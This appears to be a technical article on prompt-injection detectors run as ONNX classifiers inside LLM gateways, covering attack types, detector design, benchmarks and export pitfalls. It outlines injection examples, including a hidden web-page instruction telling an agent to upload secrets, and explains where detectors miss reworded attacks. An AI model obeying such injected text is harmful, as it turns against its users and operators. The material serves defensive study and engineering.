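# Neural prompt-injection classifiers run as ONNX models in LLM gateways: design and known weaknesses

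## What a prompt-injection classifier in a gateway does

A prompt-injection classifier is a small neural network that scores how closely a text resembles an attempt to take control of a large language model. Companies often run one inside an LLM gateway, a proxy that passes requests from their applications to language models and can inspect, change or refuse them. Many gateways load the network from a file in ONNX, an open format that stores a trained network independently of the software that trained it. When the score reaches the operator's threshold, the gateway treats the text as an injection and can keep it from the model.

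Prompt injection is text meant to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022, naming it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text entered in a web form runs as a command on the site's database.

### Why a language model cannot separate instructions from data

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so the database engine can never interpret the data as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never get an equivalent defence, because they only predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, without distinguishing data from instructions. IBM's *What is a prompt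 injection attack?* attributes the weakness to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the user's input both being strings of ordinary language. The model therefore cannot tell them apart by type and has to rely on its training and the wording.

Model developers use role tags to label each stretch of text as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself, and they train the model to give some roles more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how far those tags register inside a model. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, on identical web text inside different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied the probes to text whose style and tag disagreed, and found that style outweighed the tag. When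 text in the style of a user's request was placed inside a tool tag, the probes still gave it a 79% to 88% probability of being user text in three models.

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) found that models often answer unrelated questions placed in text they are only supposed to process. In one task, the model had to judge the sentiment of a remark about a product launch, and the remark ended by asking for the name of a group of crows. If the output contained the word "murder", the model had answered the question. The separation score is the share of questions that a model leaves unanswered when they appear in the data, counting only those it answers when they appear among its instructions. Nine models of that period scored between 13.3% and 73.2%, and the more capable models did no better than the weaker ones. The test was a little hard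 on them because it put the data in the user's turn, where models are trained to expect requests. A carefully worded prompt raised GPT-4's score from 20.8% to 95.3%. Fine-tuning raised the average score of seven open models to 95.5%, but they then answered only 50.0% of the questions they were supposed to answer, down from 67.8%.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In direct injection, the user types the injected instruction. For example, an operator sets up a model to translate user input into French, and a user asks it to write a limerick instead. The injection succeeds if the model writes the limerick.

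In indirect injection, the injected text is in something the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a document, a web page or the result of a tool call. Zverev and colleagues give a harmless example in which a user asked a model to summarise some emails, including one from a colleague planning a team event who asked for a confirmation. The model tried to send the confirmation, although its instructions told it never to act on requests inside emails. If an attacker had written that email, this would have been indirect injection.

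A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to make a model break its own safety rules. A mild example is asking a chatbot to play a foul-mouthed pirate to get it to swear when it would otherwise decline.

People disagree about whether a jailbreak is a kind of prompt injection. Willison (2024) complained that many writers say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. By his definition, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, injection requires an application to join untrusted text to a trusted prompt. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, however, counts jailbreaking as a form of injection. Mend's *prompt injection detection* documents two separate detectors, one for threats in external data and one for users who try to get around safety rules, each with its own training distribution. The distinction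 affects comparisons of recall, because a classifier never trained on jailbreaks will score poorly on a test set that labels them as attacks, and that score is a weak measure of how well it detects injection.

### The path of a request

Firms build gateways for reasons mostly unrelated to injection. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes PayPal's gateway, which in September 2026 served more than 12,000 developers and handled roughly 200 billion tokens a day across more than 100 models. According to the paper, when each application connects directly to each vendor, access keys spread through the company, every program depends on one vendor's request format, nobody controls the total bill, and each team logs and protects data in its own way. A gateway handles all of this centrally, which also makes it a convenient place for a filter.

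At PayPal, an application sends its request to the gateway with an internal credential. The gateway waits for the whole request body because it contains the name of the requested model. It then authenticates the caller, checks whether the caller may use that model, obtains the vendor's credential, checks rate and spending limits, and translates the request into the vendor's format. The response returns through the gateway, which translates it piece by piece and counts the tokens. Where a use case requires it, the gateway also uses pattern rules and a detection model to search the prompt for personal and payment data before anything leaves the company. It can then block the request, redact the data, or replace the data with pseudonyms that it can later reverse. An injection classifier can run at the same point, when the gateway has the full prompt but has not yet called the model.

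The gateway sends the classifier all or selected parts of the text and gets a score back. Most of these networks are encoder classifiers, transformers that read a whole text at once and output a score for each class without generating text. Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner*, part of the open-source library LLM Guard, returns the prompt, a flag for whether it is valid, and a risk score. The example in the documentation sets the threshold at 0.5. Protect AI advises against running the scanner on system prompts because it built the scanner for user input. The advice makes sense because system prompts, like most injections, consist of instructions to a model.

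The operator chooses how the gateway responds to a detected injection. The simplest response is to block the request, so that the application receives an error and the model receives nothing. The gateway can also flag the request and let it through. Apache APISIX's *ai lakera guard* documents a plugin that connects the APISIX gateway to a commercial detection service and offers both options, called "block" and "alert". Operators use alert mode to test a filter on live traffic and count its false alarms before letting it block requests.

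Removing the suspicious passage and forwarding the rest takes more care. A single score for a long document does not show where the passage is, so the gateway has to split the text and score each piece. It should also tell the application that it removed text. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) lists discarding prompt history among the things that gateways may do without their clients' knowledge. Clients would find it just as hard to notice text removed for security reasons.

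The last option is a second, slower check by another detector or a person. If the gateway reserves that check for scores near the threshold, a harmless prompt that scores 0.99 is never reviewed. Sending every flagged prompt for review fixes this but means more reviews, and it still misses attacks that scored low.

The operator must also decide what happens when the classifier crashes or takes too long. The gateway can either refuse the request (fail closed) or forward it unchecked (fail open). APISIX has a separate setting for this, which applies even in alert mode. Sasidharan and colleagues chose to fail closed for access control and data protection, and to fail open for monitoring. They reasoned that a protective rule is useless if it lapses during an outage.

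### How to measure a classifier

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, treats the detector as a gate that can err by letting an attack through or by blocking a legitimate request. The usual measures all come from counting these two errors, for example on a hypothetical test with 100 attacks and 900 harmless prompts.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
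| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 99 | 901 | 1,000 |

- Recall is the share of attacks that the classifier flags: 90 / 100, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags: 9 / 900, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks: 90 / 99, or about 91%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here comes to about 0.90.

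Precision and F1 depend on how common attacks are in the test, so they are unreliable guides to performance on live traffic. If the same classifier, with the same recall and false-positive rate, receives 10 attacks among 100,000 harmless prompts, it catches 9 attacks and raises 1,000 false alarms. Its precision falls from 91% to under 1%, and its F1 from 0.90 to about 0.02.

All four numbers also apply to only one threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, ROC-AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking gives 1.0 and random scoring gives 0.5. ROC-AUC is useful for comparing classifiers whose makers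 set their thresholds differently, but Shire and Kim point out that it weights every region of the curve equally and does not describe performance at any particular threshold, such as the one a gateway uses.

### Pattern rules and language-model judges

The simplest alternative to a classifier is a list of patterns. Kong's *AI Prompt Guard Policy* lets a gateway operator write deny and allow lists of regular expressions, which formally describe character sequences. A match on the deny list blocks the request even if the text also matches the allow list. The filter examines only messages with the user role, so it would miss an injection in a message with a tool role. Rules run fast, and an operator can see exactly which pattern matched. They also suit narrow, mechanical jobs such as spotting invisible Unicode characters, for which Kong supplies ready-made expressions.

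Rules fail when attacks are reworded, and David C warns against deny-lists because an attacker has infinitely many ways to rephrase. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested the rules of his own open-source detector, prompt-shield, with its other components switched off. Across three public benchmarks, the rules caught about 92% of attacks that openly tried to override instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler indirect injections that lacked the telltale vocabulary. A much simpler rule set, which Shire and Kim wrote as a lower bound, caught 3.5% of attacks in their main test with no false alarms (precision 1.0, F1 0.067). The two results are far apart because both the rule sets and the attacks differ, so neither gives a general figure for rules. Shire and Kim's rules also flagged 22.9% of a separate collection of 1,472 harmless prompts about security and related subjects.

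A trained classifier learns from many examples of attacks and harmless text. Munirathinam says classifiers handle paraphrases better than rules do, but also raise a substantial number of false alarms when people ask legitimate questions about attacks. Classifiers need more computation than rules because each stretch of text requires a pass through a neural network, and they can process only a limited stretch at once, often 512 tokens.

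Of the three, a second language model acting as judge requires the most computation. SelfDefend, one of the systems Munirathinam reviews, uses a shadow model only to classify what the main model is about to receive. Such a judge can take the application's purpose into account if the operator describes it in the prompt, unlike a classifier that receives only a bare string. MELON, another system in his review, runs the main model twice and compares the tool calls from the two runs, so it examines what the model does as well as what it reads. Both systems add latency. A judge also has the same weak boundary between instructions and data as the main model, so the text it inspects might affect its verdict.

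General safety training alone does not make a model good at detecting injections either. Llama Guard 3-1B, a small language model that Meta trained to sort text into a broad list of safety categories, detected 42% of the injections in Shire and Kim's main test. It output a category and no continuous score, so there was no threshold to adjust. This result covers only one small model trained for a different purpose, and a larger model with instructions written for the task could do much better.

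### What a verdict leaves out

The detector in Shire and Kim's benchmark receives a single string, keeps no record of earlier requests and has no information about what the language model does afterwards. They therefore count an attack as successful when the detector labels it harmless, and they state that this does not mean the model follows the injected instructions. Readers can easily miss this distinction when a headline figure for "attack success" refers to the filter alone.

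The share of injections a classifier misses can be much higher than the share that would succeed against the model. Ye and colleagues asked an agent, a language model with access to a computer's command line, to summarise a web page. The page contained a plain, hidden injection with instructions to upload a file of secrets. In 100 attempts per model, the attack succeeded 0% to 2% of the time, except with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, where it succeeded 26% of the time. A classifier that passed every one of those pages would have had a recall of zero, but most of the agents would still rarely have uploaded the file.

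The model still can't be relied on to resist injections by itself. Across 1,000 injection attempts of varied form, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% to 70% as the model's internal representation of the injected text became more similar to that of the role the text imitated. An injection that the classifier misses can therefore do almost no harm or a great deal, and the classifier's score doesn't indicate which.

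The harm an injection can do also depends on the surrounding system. An injection that takes over a model with no tools can spoil an answer, while the same text given to an agent that can send mail or move money can do much more harm. David C recommends that designers assume the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use, and set fixed limits in ordinary software on what the system may do. He cites the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A model that reads mail from strangers would then have no access to privileged tools, whatever score the classifier gave the mail.

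## How the classifier turns text into a score

Most injection classifiers released so far share one design. Developers took an encoder that had already learned general patterns of language, added a small output layer, and trained the two together on labelled attacks and harmless prompts. The encoder usually comes from DeBERTa, a family of open models from Microsoft. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025), a paper on Meta's open-source security framework for agents, says Meta chose DeBERTa for its balance of language understanding and low latency.

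### Tokens and embeddings

A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Common words have their own token. The tokenizer splits rarer words into subwords, so "tokenizer" might become "token" and "izer", and it can break even a completely new string into short pieces. The English DeBERTa-v3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and the multilingual version, mDeBERTa, has about 250,000. The tokenizer also adds a special marker at the start of the text and another at the end.

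The tokenizer is separate from the network, and the two have to match. Token 5,000 stands for different text in another vocabulary, so with the wrong tokenizer the network would still produce a score, but it would be meaningless. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* includes code for running the company's classifier in ONNX that loads the tokenizer and the network separately. The network receives the list of token numbers and a second list that marks which are real text and which are padding.

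The network looks up each token number in an embedding table, which has one vector per vocabulary entry. In the base-size DeBERTa models, each vector has 768 numbers. At this stage, the word "ignore" has the same vector in every sentence.

The embedding table has 128,000 rows of 768 numbers, or about 98 million parameters, more than half of the 184 million in DeBERTa-v3-base. Some detectors have misleading names because they leave this table out of the count. The "86M" in Meta's Prompt Guard 2 86M counts only the backbone, which is everything except the embedding table. The model's multilingual table adds about 190 million parameters, so Hugging Face, the site where most of these models are published, lists a Vietnamese adaptation, MinhNghia's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M-vi*, at 0.3 billion. The 184-million-parameter detectors have a backbone the same size as that of Meta's "86M" model.

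### Self-attention in both directions

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the base-size models. In each layer, self-attention updates every token's vector with information from the other tokens. The layer multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that token i gives to token j is

a(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

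where d is the length of a key and the sum runs over all tokens in the text. The update for token i is the average of all the values, weighted by a(i, j). Each layer does this several times in parallel with different matrices, and then passes each vector through a small network of its own. DeBERTa adds terms for the distance between two tokens, so a word directly before another can count differently from the same word forty places away.

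In an encoder, each token can attend to the tokens before and after it, while in a model that generates text, it can attend only to those before it. A word's vector in an encoder can therefore reflect the words that follow it. For example, the vector for "ignore" in "ignore this warning" can be far from its vector in "ignore the operator's rules".

The network doesn't always make good use of context. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) plots the attention weights for a harmless question about whether to ignore a warning in some code. Protect AI's second detector put extremely high weight on "ignore" and labelled the question an injection. Li and Liu's own detector spread its weights across the sentence and labelled it harmless. Attention weights are only one part of the computation, so the plot suggests, but doesn't prove, that the single word caused the error.

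### From the summary vector to the score

After the last layer, the classifier keeps only the vector of the marker at the start of the text. The marker has no meaning of its own, but training turns its vector into a summary of the text for classification. This vector of 768 numbers is the output layer's only input.

Addagada (2026), in *Semalith v1.4*, attributes one of his classifier's worst results to this bottleneck. Semalith is a DeBERTa-v3-base model that sorts text into 22 classes, including nine kinds of attack. It detected only 18.1% of 94 harmful requests with supporting context, while the much larger Llama Guard 3-8B detected 55.3%. Addagada argues that long, harmless-looking paragraphs dominate the summary vector, and he proposes scoring the text in shorter windows or adding training examples of this kind. His result is also compatible with a gap in the training data, which the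 added examples would help fill.

The output layer computes one number per class, called a logit. For each class, it multiplies each number in the summary vector by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. With two classes and a summary vector of 768 numbers, the layer has only 1,538 parameters.

Softmax converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Suppose the logits are −1.2 for harmless and 2.3 for injection:

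score = e^2.3 / (e^−1.2 + e^2.3) = 9.974 / (0.301 + 9.974) ≈ 0.97

The score depends only on the gap between the two logits, which is 3.5 here. Logits of 8.8 and 12.3 would also give 0.97. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 2.2 gives 0.9, 4.6 gives 0.99 and 6.9 gives 0.999. Raising the threshold from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore increases the required gap by about as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.9. An operator who wants very few false alarms may find that all the useful thresholds lie just below 1, so setting the threshold on the gap itself can be easier.

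The gateway also has to read the right output. Hugging Face's standard classification function returns the most probable class and its probability, so a clearly harmless prompt comes back as "harmless, 0.99". A gateway that reads only the number would block that prompt. Mozilla.ai's *Prompt Guard* wrapper avoids this problem because its documentation defines the score as the probability of the malicious class. But according to the same documentation, Meta's repositories name the two classes only "LABEL_0" and "LABEL_1".

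A classifier with more than two classes needs a rule for which ones count as an attack. Meta's first Prompt Guard had three classes: benign, injection and jailbreak. If it scored a text 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, neither attack class would reach a threshold of 0.5, although their combined score would be 0.8. In Addagada's early evaluations, his code counted every class except "benign" as harmful, even though 11 of his 22 classes cover banking and finance, including ordinary customer questions. Correcting that rule cut the false-positive rate by 24% on average without retraining.

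### Fine-tuning with cross-entropy

Before fine-tuning, the encoder's parameters already capture general patterns of language, but the output layer's parameters are random. The training program runs a labelled text through the network, measures the error, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the network assigned to the correct class.

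If the text in the example above is an injection, p is 0.97 and the loss is about 0.03, but if it is harmless, p is 0.03 and the loss is about 3.5. Training adjusts each logit in proportion to the difference between the predicted probability and the label, so the adjustment would be about 33 times as large if the text is harmless. The texts that the network gets wrong therefore have the most effect on training.

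Addagada used typical training settings: six passes through the data, batches of 32 texts, and a learning rate of 0.00002, which is small enough to preserve most of what the encoder had already learned. He also weighted the loss by class, so an error on an indirect injection, one of the rarer classes in his data, counted six times as much as an error on a generally harmful request.

### Why a score of 0.97 is not a 97% chance

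A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that 97% of the texts it scores at 0.97 are injections. Softmax doesn't guarantee this, and there are a few reasons to expect that a fine-tuned classifier won't be well calibrated.

Scores drift towards 0 and 1 during training partly because cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the gap between the logits widens, even for texts the network already classifies correctly. Widening the gap from 3.5 to 7 lowers the loss on a correctly classified text from 0.03 to 0.0009. Once the network classifies almost all of its training texts correctly, widening these gaps is the main way left to reduce the loss. Scores for unfamiliar texts can also become extreme as a result.

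The score also depends on how common attacks were in the training data. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on data in which half the texts are attacks. A text that scores 0.97 is then about 32 times as likely to be an attack as a harmless prompt. If live traffic has one attack per 10,000 harmless prompts, the odds for a text with the same score are only 32 to 10,000, or about a 0.3% chance of an attack. This calculation assumes that attacks and harmless prompts look the same in live traffic as they did in training. If they don't, the 32-to-1 ratio is also unreliable, and the softmax output doesn't show that a text is unfamiliar.

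Developers can partly correct for overconfidence by dividing the logits by a constant chosen on separate labelled data. Dividing by 2 would lower the example's score from 0.97 to 0.85. It wouldn't change the order in which texts rank, so recall and the false-positive rate stay the same once the operator moves the threshold to match. Addagada calls his classifier "calibrated", but he means that it has a low rate of false alarms on harmless agent requests.

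### The main released detectors

deepset, a German AI company, was one of the early publishers of an open injection classifier. Laiyer.ai, which started LLM Guard, published another, and Protect AI released the second version of it. Meta has released two generations of Prompt Guard. Li and Liu's InjecGuard now goes by the name PIGuard.

| Detector | Base model | Parameters | Languages | Classes | Intended target |
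|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | DeBERTa-v3-base | 184M | English, German | legitimate, injection | prompt injection |
| Protect AI v1 | DeBERTa-v3-base | 184M | English | no injection, injection | prompt injection |
| Protect AI v2 | DeBERTa-v3-base | 184M | English | benign, injection | prompt injection, excluding jailbreaks |
| Prompt Guard 1 | mDeBERTa-v3-base | 86M backbone, about 280M in all | multilingual | benign, injection, jailbreak | injected instructions in data, and jailbreaks |
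| Prompt Guard 2 86M | mDeBERTa-v3-base | 86M backbone, about 280M in all | multilingual, tested in eight | benign, malicious | explicit attempts to override instructions |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | DeBERTa-v3-xsmall | 22M backbone, about 70M in all | mainly English | benign, malicious | the same, on weaker hardware |
| PIGuard | DeBERTa-v3-base | 184M | mainly English | benign, injection | direct and indirect injection, with fewer false alarms |

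Some developers are starting to use ModernBERT, a newer encoder, instead of DeBERTa. ModernBERT's base version has 149 million parameters and can read up to 8,192 tokens at once, while developers usually run DeBERTa classifiers on 512 or fewer. PyPI (2026), the Python package index, lists a set of guards for coding agents that includes one classifier built on ModernBERT and one on DeBERTa.

Developers could also use a larger encoder, but it may help little. Addagada found that DeBERTa-v3-large, which has 304 million parameters, had an average F1 across his classes of 0.879, against 0.876 for the base model, and took roughly twice as long to run. He concluded that his training data was limiting performance, because the classes with poor results also had few examples.

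Developers report very high accuracy for their classifiers when the test data resembles the training data. PromptLayer's *deberta-v3-base-injection*, a summary of deepset's model, lists the model's accuracy as 99.14%. Laiyer.ai reported 99.99% for the first version of its detector in the *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection*, and Protect AI reported 99.93% for the second.

Protect AI also tested both versions on 20,000 prompts from datasets it hadn't used for training. It reported 95.25% accuracy, 91.59% precision and 99.74% recall for v2, and 94.8%, 90.9% and 99.6% for v1. The error rate for v2 was 4.75% on these prompts, almost 70 times the 0.07% on the original evaluation set.

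The company doesn't list a false-positive rate, but its three figures for v2 imply one of about 9.3%, or one harmless prompt in eleven. The figures fit a test with about 10,090 attacks and 9,910 harmless prompts, in which v2 missed about 26 attacks and flagged about 920 harmless prompts. Few operators could accept that false-positive rate on live traffic. The same calculation gives about 10% for v1. The figures are the developer's own measurements, and they apply only within the limits that Protect AI states for v2: it handles only English, doesn't detect jailbreaks, and produces false alarms on system prompts.

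Li and Liu report that InjecGuard's accuracy, averaged over attacks, ordinary harmless prompts and harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks, was above 83%, close to GPT-4o's. They built the third group to expose over-defense, and it lowers the average of any detector that reacts to single words. This makes their test harder than deepset's, so the 83% can't be compared with deepset's 99%. *SpanGuard* (2026), a paper on defending against indirect injection, likewise describes PIGuard's aim as detecting both kinds of injection with fewer false positives.

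### What changed in Prompt Guard 2

*Prompt Guard 86M* defined injection for Meta's first Prompt Guard broadly enough to cover any unintended instruction in untrusted data. One example of injection in Meta's Hugging Face record for the model politely asks for one product to be recommended over all others. A classifier that receives only the text cannot tell whether this request came from a web page, where it could well be an attack, or from a shop's own marketing team, where it would be normal.

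Chennabasappa and colleagues found that this broad target caused too many false alarms when the classifier had no information about the user's intent or the application's purpose. For Prompt Guard 2, they dropped the injection class and narrowed the target to explicit techniques, such as telling a model to disregard its instructions, assigning it a deceptive role, or imitating the special formatting of its prompts. Meta's model card, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, defines a prompt as malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful or likely to succeed.

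Meta's terminology can be confusing. *LlamaFirewall* describes the new target as "jailbreaks", while the card mentions both injections and jailbreaks. *PromptShield* (2025), a paper on detecting injections, reports that the first Prompt Guard's developers said its jailbreak class was closer to the usual meaning of prompt injection, so the paper's experiments used that class as the injection score.

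Meta also changed the loss. The developers kept cross-entropy and added a penalty based on energy, a quantity computed from the same logits:

energy = −ln(e^z1 + e^z2)

For the logits −1.2 and 2.3, the energy is −2.33. Large logits make the energy strongly negative, which the new loss penalises on harmless prompts. If a harmless training prompt has logits of 8 for harmless and −8 for malicious, shrinking them to 3 and −3 raises the cross-entropy by only about 0.0025 but moves the energy from −8 to −3, so the reduction in the penalty can easily outweigh the lost confidence. Meta wanted to stop the network from fitting its harmless training examples too closely and then misjudging unfamiliar harmless text.

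The third change was to the tokenizer, which Meta hardened against inserted spaces and words broken into fragments.

Meta tested all three models on a private collection of prompts from datasets it had kept out of training. The multilingual version of the collection used machine translations of the prompts into eight more languages.

| Model | ROC-AUC, English | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate, English | ROC-AUC, multilingual |
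|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 0.983 |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.998 | 97.5% | 0.995 |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0.995 | 88.7% | 0.942 |

*LlamaFirewall* gives a ROC-AUC of 0.98 where the model card gives 0.998. One is probably a misprint, and a recall of 97.5% at that false-positive rate is possible with either. Prompt Guard 1 missed almost four in five attacks at this strict threshold, despite its ROC-AUC of 0.987. Meta credits the new loss for the jump in recall, but the training data and the definition of an attack changed at the same time, so it's impossible to tell from the scores how much the loss contributed.

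Chennabasappa and colleagues compared Prompt Guard 2 86M with other detectors on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents carry out realistic tasks while tool results contain injections. They replayed recorded runs of ten language models and counted an attack as prevented if the classifier flagged it at any point. Without a defence, 17.6% of the attacks succeeded. Prompt Guard 2 86M lowered this to 7.5%, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 47.7% to 47.0%.

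Meta then adjusted each detector's threshold until it reduced the number of completed tasks by 3%. Prompt Guard 2 86M prevented 81.2% of attacks and the 22M version 78.4%, compared with 67.6% for Prompt Guard 1, 22.2% for Protect AI's detector and 13.5% for deepset's. Meta developed the top-ranked models itself, and the recorded attacks all used one style of injection. Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that Prompt Guard alone may not be enough against more varied attacks, and recommend adding AlignmentCheck, a large language model that compares an agent's actions with the user's goal. Together, the two lowered the attack success rate to 1.75%, but the task completion rate fell to 42.7%.

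Addagada's results for the 86M model are hard to reconcile with Meta's. He reports that it flagged 96% of 208 harmless requests to agents, 98% of the harmless messages in ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, and almost all of AdvBench, a collection of openly harmful requests. Most AdvBench requests don't try to override instructions, so they fall outside Meta's definition. A classifier that flagged nearly everything would have severely disrupted the agents' work in AgentDojo, where the loss was 1.5%. An error in converting the model's labels into verdicts, like the one Addagada found in his own evaluation, could produce results like his. Addagada, who has a competing product, instead interprets them as the behaviour Meta designed for. An operator can check for a conversion error by running known harmless prompts through the installed classifier.

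### Which detectors still have support

LLM Guard, the library that popularised Protect AI's detectors, no longer has active developers. Ben writes in *LLM Guard Is Archived* that its GitHub repository became read-only on July 9, 2026, after Palo Alto Networks had bought Protect AI and development had slowed. Ben works for Grepture, which sells a competing gateway, but Cankurt's *LLM Guard* also lists the project as archived, with its last release in May 2025. Cankurt adds that Protect AI says it has also stopped maintaining its Hugging Face models, which include both versions of the injection detector. The library still installs and the models still run, so a gateway that uses them will show no sign of the change.

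A community fork, which PyPI's *llm guardrails maintained* describes as actively developed, has fixed security flaws in LLM Guard's dependencies. These fixes keep the software safe to run, but the detector must be retrained to learn about new attacks.

In its *Prompt Guard* documentation, Meta tells developers to move from the first Prompt Guard to Prompt Guard 2, and suggests the 22M version for those with limited hardware and only English text. The first Prompt Guard is still widely used, with about 4.5 million downloads on Hugging Face. Of the detectors described here, Prompt Guard 2 and the ModernBERT package, which had a release in May 2026, have the clearest signs of current support.

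## What changes when the model is exported to ONNX

Developers usually train injection classifiers in PyTorch, a Python library, while gateway teams often write in Go, Rust or Java. Exporting a classifier to ONNX gives those teams a file they can run without Python. A correct export at full precision leaves the scores almost unchanged. The bigger risks come from what the file omits, such as the tokenizer, and from compressing the network to 8-bit integers afterwards.

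### What an ONNX file holds and omits

An ONNX file describes the network as a graph. Each node names one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, along with its inputs and outputs. Named arrays called initializers hold the trained weights, including the embedding table. The file also declares the name, data type and shape of each graph input and output. AgentGuard's *PIGuard-onnx*, an export of Li and Liu's detector, takes two inputs: `input_ids`, which holds the token numbers, and `attention_mask`, which marks each token as real or padding. Its output, `logits`, holds two numbers per text.

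Each file also records the version of the standard operator set, or opset, it uses. Under the ONNX specification, a runtime must support every operator in that set or reject the file. ONNX's *API Reference* lists the current version as 28, while the PIGuard export uses 17. An old version isn't a problem in itself, because the specification forbids later versions from changing what a stable operator does.

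The ONNX graph takes token IDs as input and outputs logits, so the gateway needs other files to tokenize the text and interpret the logits. Prompt Security's *Prompt-Guard-86M_onnx*, a conversion of Meta's first Prompt Guard, has a 16 MB tokenizer file and a 1 kB configuration file alongside the graph. The configuration file usually contains the label map, which assigns a class name to each logit.

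The threshold often appears only in the documentation. AgentGuard recommends blocking at 0.9 because 0.5 blocks too much harmless text. In a comment in its Go example, HikmaAI recommends 0.85 for its export of Protect AI's second detector. A developer could put the labels and threshold in the ONNX file's optional metadata, but the specification defines standard fields only for the model's author and licence, so a gateway may not find them there.

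### From export to inference

PyTorch's exporter typically runs the network on a sample input and records the operations. Laiyer converted deepset's detector for LLM Guard using Optimum, a Hugging Face library that automates the export.

Exporting a model by recording its run on a sample input can make properties of that sample fixed requirements of the exported graph. DanKau describes this problem in *G2-Guard (ONNX)*, an export of GLiGuard, which is a DeBERTa-based safety classifier that receives its list of possible labels with each request. PyTorch's standard attention module fixed the number of labels at the number in the sample, so the exported graph would have rejected any other number. DanKau rewrote that part of the network before exporting it. In a classifier with fixed labels, the same mistake could fix the text length or the number of texts per batch, so it makes sense to test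 an export on several lengths.

*Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters*, a 2023 study of failures in two ONNX converters, found that 56% were crashes and 33% were wrong models, where the conversion finished but the result behaved differently from the original. A wrong model can go into service because, unlike a crash, it doesn't stop the deployment. These percentages are shares of known failures, so they don't show how often conversion fails.

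ONNX Runtime then optimizes the graph by merging operations that it can compute together and removing redundant ones. For transformers, it can replace the many small operations in an attention layer with a single large one, which mainly affects speed.

The gateway then creates a session, usually once at start-up. ONNX Runtime loads the file, optimizes the graph if the developer hasn't already done so, and assigns each operation to an execution provider, the component that runs it on a particular kind of hardware. ONNX Runtime may not use the provider that the gateway requests. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) requested the XNNPACK provider on a Raspberry Pi. ONNX Runtime raised no error but ran everything on its default CPU provider. They recommend checking the runtime's record of each run instead of the session's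 list of providers.

For each request, the gateway tokenizes the text, passes the two lists of integers to the session, receives the logits and applies softmax. The setup needs little code. The Rust example by itsVentie in *Nano-Guard Quantized & Compiled Artifacts* loads the tokenizer from a separate file, chooses an optimization level and opens the session.

Without ONNX, a team with a Go gateway would probably have to run PyTorch in a separate Python service and call it over the network, which adds many dependencies and another component that can fail. DanKau published G2-Guard so that a Java service from the security company SecuPi could use the model without PyTorch. The format also suits places where a full runtime won't fit. The model *bert-tiny-injection-detector*, which has only 4.4 million parameters, was built for Fastly Compute, which runs customers' code on servers close to their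 users. It is tagged for tract, an alternative ONNX runtime written in Rust.

### How large the file should be

Almost all of an ONNX classifier file is weights, so its size should be close to the parameter count times the bytes per parameter. The 184 million parameters of a DeBERTa-v3-base detector take 736 MB at 4 bytes each (32-bit floating point, or FP32), 368 MB at 2 bytes (FP16) and 184 MB at 1 byte (INT8). AgentGuard's two PIGuard files fit this estimate, at 736 MB and 369 MB.

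Prompt Guard 86M has about 278 million parameters including its embedding table, which take up about 1.11 GB at FP32. Prompt Security's file is 1.12 GB.

Some published file sizes don't match the models' descriptions. HikmaAI says it exported a DeBERTa-v3-base model, which has 184 million parameters, without retraining it, but it lists the FP32 file at 467 MB, enough for only 117 million. It lists the INT8 file at 233 MB, half the FP32 size, whereas a full conversion to 8 bits would leave a quarter. *Prompt Injection Detector*, an INT8 model advertised as DeBERTa-v3-base, takes 83 MB, less than half of what 184 million parameters would need at one byte each.

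| File | Stated or implied parameters | Expected size | Published size |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, FP32 | 184M | 736 MB | 736 MB |
| PIGuard, FP16 | 184M | 368 MB | 369 MB |
| Prompt Guard 86M, FP32 | 278M | 1.11 GB | 1.12 GB |
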